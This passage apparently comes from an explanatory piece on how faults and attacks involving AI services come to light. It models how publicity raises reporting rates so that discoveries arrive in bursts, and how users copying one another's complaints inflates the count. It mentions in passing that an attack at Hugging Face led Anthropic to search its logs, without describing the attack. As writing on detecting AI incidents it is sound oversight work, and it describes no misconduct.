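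Publicity can raise q while reports are still coming in. With q at 0.001, the example service would take 100 days to produce one report and 3,000 days to produce 30. If the first report gets wide attention and raises q to 0.1, the other 29 arrive in 29 days, for a total of 129 days. Publicity about one company can have the same effect at another, as it did when the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own logs. Discoveries therefore tend to come in bursts, and a year with few discoveries across the industry may mean only that nobody has yet described what to look for.

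Users also copy one another's complaints. If one person a day independently notices a problem and each prompts nine others to repeat the complaint, 30 reports arrive in three days instead of 30 days, but they contain only three independent observations. Copying can even produce 30 reports of a fault that doesn't exist. A developer can partly correct for this by counting only reports that include their own transcript of a conversation from before the first public complaint.
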